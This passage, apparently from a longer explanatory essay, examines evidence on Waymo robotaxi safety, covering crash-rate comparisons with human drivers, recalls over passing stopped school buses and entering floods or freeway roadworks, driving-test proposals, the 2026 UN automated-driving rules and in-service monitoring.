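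| Worst outcome of the crash | Expected with human drivers | Waymo | Reduction | Approximate 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 58 | 3 | 95% | 85% to 99% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 437 | 80 | 82% | 77% to 85% |
| Any reported injury | 1,024 | 183 | 82% | 79% to 85% |

The counts here are calculated from Waymo's published percentages and differences, and the intervals do not include uncertainty in the human rate. The comparison includes crashes that were other people's fault. It leaves out crashes in which nothing touched the Waymo car, even if the car contributed to them, because police records of human crashes also leave out vehicles that had no contact.

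Waymo's total is close to RAND's 275 million miles, but this doesn't show that its cars kill fewer people than human drivers do. RAND's figure assumes no deaths, while Waymo's top category combines deaths with serious injuries. The national death rate also includes freeways, while Waymo's comparison covers only surface streets. And the software changed many times over those miles, so the total doesn't measure the performance of a single policy.

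Waymo did this analysis itself. Its researchers have published the method in peer-reviewed papers, including *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, 2025), which covered the first 56.7 million miles. The company also publishes a list of the crashes it counted, which federal rules require it to report. Outsiders can therefore repeat the calculation, though they still depend on Waymo for the number of miles.

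The human benchmark in this comparison is less certain. Kalra and Paddock, writing long before the comparison was made, gave reasons to distrust any fixed benchmark. Many crashes go unreported, and researchers disagree about how many. Human driving also gets safer as cars improve. Deaths per 100 million miles fell from 1.73 in 1994 to 1.09 in 2013.

Waymo assumes that people fail to report 32% of injury crashes and raises the human crash rate to account for them. Without that adjustment, the reduction in injury crashes would be about 74% instead of 82%, so the finding that Waymo's cars have fewer injury crashes doesn't depend on it. Waymo makes no such adjustment for crashes that cause serious injuries or deploy airbags, which probably makes its cars look slightly worse in those comparisons.

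A more important objection is that "average human drivers" include people who are drunk, exhausted or looking at a phone. Alcohol was a factor in 41% of fatal US crashes, according to figures RAND used. A city deciding whether to allow robotaxis may reasonably compare them with the average driver, because its roads include all these people, but that comparison may be less relevant to a sober person deciding whether to take a robotaxi or drive. Waymo says there is too little data on how far sober, attentive people drive to calculate their crash rate. Even if their rate of serious crashes were half the average, they would have had about 29 over this distance, far more than Waymo's three.

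The size of the reduction also varies between cities, and is smallest in Los Angeles, at 65%. Human drivers' rate of injury crashes is 6.71 per million miles in San Francisco and 1.95 in Phoenix, while Waymo's rates are 0.67 and 0.56. Waymo's cars may cope especially well with busy streets, or the human figures may be less accurate in some places. Waymo weights the human rates towards the parts of each city where it drives most, but it can't adjust them for time of day, which also affects risk.

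None of these objections can explain the whole gap. Waymo's cars very probably have far fewer injury crashes than the average driver on the same city streets, although the exact percentage is uncertain. The record doesn't show how the cars would perform in snow, because snow is as rare in these cities as in the flat, dry city where the imaginary taxi company trained its network.

### Passing stopped school buses

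When a school bus in the United States stops for children, it flashes red lights and extends a stop sign. Drivers in Texas, as in other states, must stop and wait, because a child may be about to cross. In autumn 2025, Waymo's cars repeatedly stopped or slowed for school buses and then drove past while the lights were still flashing.

Waymo explained how this happened in *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), which it filed with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US vehicle safety regulator. The cars had a feature that kept them from blocking priority vehicles, including school buses. The feature had not caused this behaviour until a software release on 20 August changed how the cars predicted what other road users would do next. With the new predictions, the software sometimes treated a car waiting for a school bus as blocking the bus, and moved the car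 on to clear the path.

The release reached most of the fleet in mid-September, and Waymo's monitoring recorded the first known case on 22 September. Engineers identified the cause in October. Waymo installed a fix on all affected cars between 5 and 17 November, after what it calls successful validation, and formally recalled 3,067 vehicles in December. It knew of 12 police citations and no collisions.

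Waymo's cars continued to pass school buses illegally in Austin. On 24 November, the head of NHTSA's defects office emailed Waymo to ask whether it had developed a fix (Topka, 2025, *School Bus Follow Up Austin*). Austin's school district had counted 19 violations by then. Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025) reports that the district told NHTSA of five incidents in November after Waymo said it had updated the software. Some of the five may have involved cars that were still waiting for the update, but that can't explain the violations in January. School Transportation News' *Waymo driverless vehicles continue to illegally pass school buses* reports that the district had counted 24 violations by mid-January.

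One of them, on 12 January 2026, had a different cause. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates transport accidents, gives a preliminary account in *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), but has not yet decided on a probable cause. A Waymo car with nobody inside was the first vehicle to stop for a school bus in Austin. It then sent a question to a remote assistant, a person who advises the cars from a distance: "is this a school bus with active signals?" The assistant, in Michigan, answered "No", and the car drove past while the bus's stop arms were still out.

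Five human drivers also passed that bus, four of them before the Waymo car did. Waymo has claimed since its November update that its cars are better than people at stopping for school buses. That may be true, but supporting it would require counting how many stopped buses Waymo's cars and human drivers each encountered and how many each passed.

NHTSA later began investigating whether the recall had worked. The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026) says the investigation covers 2,895 vehicles and that most of the violations occurred after Waymo said it had installed the fix everywhere. Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements and received no citations since March 2026. If so, the problem may now be mostly solved, but several months later than the company first thought.

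### Floods and roadworks

On 20 April 2026, another empty Waymo car came to a flooded stretch of road with a speed limit of 40 miles an hour. The car detected water that might be too deep to cross, slowed down and kept going, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026). The Miami Herald's *Waymo recalls thousands of its driverless cars after some failed to avoid flooded roads* places the event in San Antonio.

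Waymo's recall of 3,791 vehicles covered every version of its driverless software since March 2022. The fault may therefore have gone unnoticed for four years because the cars rarely encountered deep water on fast roads. Waymo's first remedy used weather controls and map changes, without altering the driving software, to keep the cars off fast roads that were likely to flood while engineers worked on a permanent fix. This resembles the provisional licence that Sivak and Schoettle proposed for vehicles that can't yet handle certain conditions, but its effectiveness depends on how well Waymo can predict where floods will occur.

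Driverless cars have also had trouble with freeway roadworks. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) says that a car might drive at speed into a freeway construction zone because it failed to recognise the zone or gave too much priority to avoiding another hazard. The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control* (2026) says that California's motor vehicle department barred Waymo from the state's freeways after a series of such incidents, and that Waymo then stopped using freeways nationwide. The same report describes a crash at a junction where a police officer was directing traffic. The car followed the officer's directions until something briefly blocked its view.

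In several of these cases, the car detected what mattered but then responded wrongly. Cars had stopped for the school bus and detected the floodwater, so a test of whether they can recognise a school bus or a flood would have missed both faults.

These recalls are better evidence about how well companies can predict the behaviour of any complicated driving system than about how well learned policies generalise. Driverless cars combine neural networks with rules, maps and other hand-written software, and with remote staff. The recall reports on school buses and floods leave the field for the defect's cause blank, and neither identifies a learned component as the cause. A rule against blocking buses could produce the same behaviour in a car with no neural network.

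### How a safe fleet can keep making the same mistake

Waymo's crash record is compatible with its school bus violations, because passing a school bus without hitting anyone isn't a crash and so isn't counted in the comparison with human drivers. Even a fairly dangerous fault would barely change that comparison. If each of Austin's 24 violations had a 1% chance of seriously injuring a child (an invented figure), the expected number of extra serious crashes would be 0.24, compared with the 55 that Waymo says its cars avoided.

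When reporters asked about the buses, a Waymo spokesperson cited the company's low rate of pedestrian injuries, according to The Independent. That rate is relevant to whether robotaxis make a city safer overall, but a school district can't use it to determine whether the cars will stop for its buses.

A repair can pass its tests and still fall short, as this fix did, possibly because there were too few tests. Waymo's report doesn't say how many encounters it tested, so the numbers in this example are invented. If a repaired car still illegally passed one stopped bus in 500, it would have a 67% chance of getting through 200 test encounters without a mistake. A fleet of these cars that met 1,000 stopped buses a week would commit about two violations each week.

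Another reason is that engineers fix only the cause they have found. The November update stopped the cars from prioritizing clearing a bus's path over their duty to wait, and Waymo says it included other improvements around school buses, but the update could not stop a remote assistant from giving a wrong answer. Waymo has also worked with the Austin district to collect data on "various light patterns and conditions", in the spokesperson's words, so the company may have suspected that its earlier data on the buses' lights were incomplete.

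### Should a car have to pass a driving test?

In May 2012, Nevada officials gave one of Google's self-driving cars a road test around Las Vegas and then licensed it for testing on public roads. IEEE Spectrum later reported that Google had chosen the route and that its engineers took control twice during the drive. The test was roughly what a learner would face, but a learner would fail if the examiner had to take over.

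Henry Liu, who directs Mcity and helped design its assessment, wants regulators to require a basic driving test as a minimum. This is a reasonable proposal because a test with published scenarios applies equally to every developer, produces results the public can understand, such as "hit a cyclist in scenario 3", and doesn't rely on a company's description of its own work. Autoware's 224 failed cases at Mcity would have been enough to keep it off the road without a review of its safety documents.

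Critics of the idea object that passing such a test would show little without evidence that the engineering is sound and that the system has something like the maturity that a minimum age is meant to ensure in people. They don't usually deny that a car should be able to pass. The faults found in Waymo's cars mostly support this objection. A general driving test would probably not have included a flooded road with a 40-mile-an-hour limit. It might have included a stopped school bus, but Waymo's cars could have passed in July and then failed in September, after the new release. The regulator would have needed to repeat the test after every update, with buses in enough different positions to trigger the mistaken prediction.

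The disagreement is smaller than it looks, because failing the test is stronger evidence than passing it. A car that can't stop for a pedestrian on a clear day isn't ready, regardless of its developer's paperwork, but one that can stop may still have any of the faults described above. Liu's proposal relies only on the first point, because it uses the test as a minimum. The danger is that politicians or customers would treat a pass as approval of everything else, as they reasonably do with human drivers.

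### The UN rules of 2026

The United Nations body that writes vehicle rules adopted two sets for automated driving on 24 June 2026. UNECE's *Automated Driving Systems* (2026) covers a regulation for countries where authorities approve vehicles before sale. UNECE's *ADS* (2026) covers a similar global technical regulation that also suits countries with other systems, such as the United States, where manufacturers certify their own vehicles. Japan's representative, who co-chaired the drafting group, told the body in March that both sets rely more on the manufacturer's safety management, safety case and monitoring in service than on strict tests with fixed pass marks.

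A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Waymo already writes one, and says it uses the safety case, not its crash comparison, to decide whether new software is ready. In a safety case, the developer should state and defend the assumptions that link test results to performance on the road, which driving examiners rarely have to spell out.

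The rules also require tests in simulation, on a track and on public roads, and manufacturers must show that their simulations are credible. Each part of the rules addresses some of the problems that Waymo's cars and earlier tests revealed.

| Requirement | What it helps with | What it leaves |
|---|---|---|
| Audit of safety management | Careless updates and slow responses to known faults | Interactions that competent engineers don't foresee |
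| Safety case | Unstated assumptions about how tests relate to the road | Assumptions that are stated, plausible and wrong |
| Credible simulation | Situations too rare or dangerous to stage, and simulators that nobody has checked against reality | Conditions outside those checks |
| Track and road tests | Lack of basic skill, and faults in real sensors and brakes | Rare failures, and faults added by later updates |
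| Monitoring and reporting in service | Faults that no test included, and repairs that don't work | Harm that occurs before anyone notices the fault |

Waymo already had versions of several of these safeguards when its cars began passing school buses. Its recall report describes monitoring in the field, a committee that approved an urgent fix, a validation step and a senior safety board. With these in place, Waymo found the fault quickly, and no collisions resulted. But the safeguards didn't prevent the fault, and the company believed it had solved the problem before it had. A country that adopts the UN rules should expect similar results from a careful manufacturer. The rules may make a bigger difference to careless manufacturers, which might otherwise have no such procedures.

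Relying less on pass marks also makes approval harder to judge. Anyone can check whether a car stopped within 30 metres, but assessing a long safety case takes expertise, and two authorities may reach different verdicts on the same one. The drafting group has been working on a guide to interpretation, which should help. According to its representative, China has gone further towards detailed requirements, with national rules that add to the UN draft. A fixed test is easier to apply consistently, although developers can tune their systems to it. Authorities that use the UN rules could still require a basic test like Liu's as part of the evidence.

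### What monitoring can find

Monitoring cars in service partly solves RAND's problem, because a working fleet covers distances that no test fleet could. If a fault appears about once in 10 million miles, a fleet that drives 4 million miles a week has a 95% chance of encountering it within seven and a half weeks. RAND's hypothetical test fleet of 100 cars, driving day and night, would need about 16 months for the same chance. Kalra and Paddock recommended using early deployments this way, with regulators reviewing the results and changing the rules as they learned.

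Someone also has to recognise the fault when it happens. Crash reports would not have revealed the school bus problem, because there were no crashes. Waymo's engineers found it in their own data, but much of the outside evidence came from Austin's school district, whose buses carry cameras that film passing cars. Few other hazards are recorded independently. If a robotaxi drives too close to a cyclist and nobody is hurt, the company that runs the car may have the only record.

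Monitoring rules therefore need to specify which events companies must report besides crashes, such as traffic violations and wrong answers from remote assistants, and require them to report how often their cars met situations where those events could occur. Waymo's statement that it has had no citations since March is encouraging, but it would be more informative with the number of stopped school buses its cars have encountered since then. If the cars stopped correctly for 3,000 in a row, and those encounters were a fair sample, the rule of three would put the remaining violation rate below about one in 1,000.
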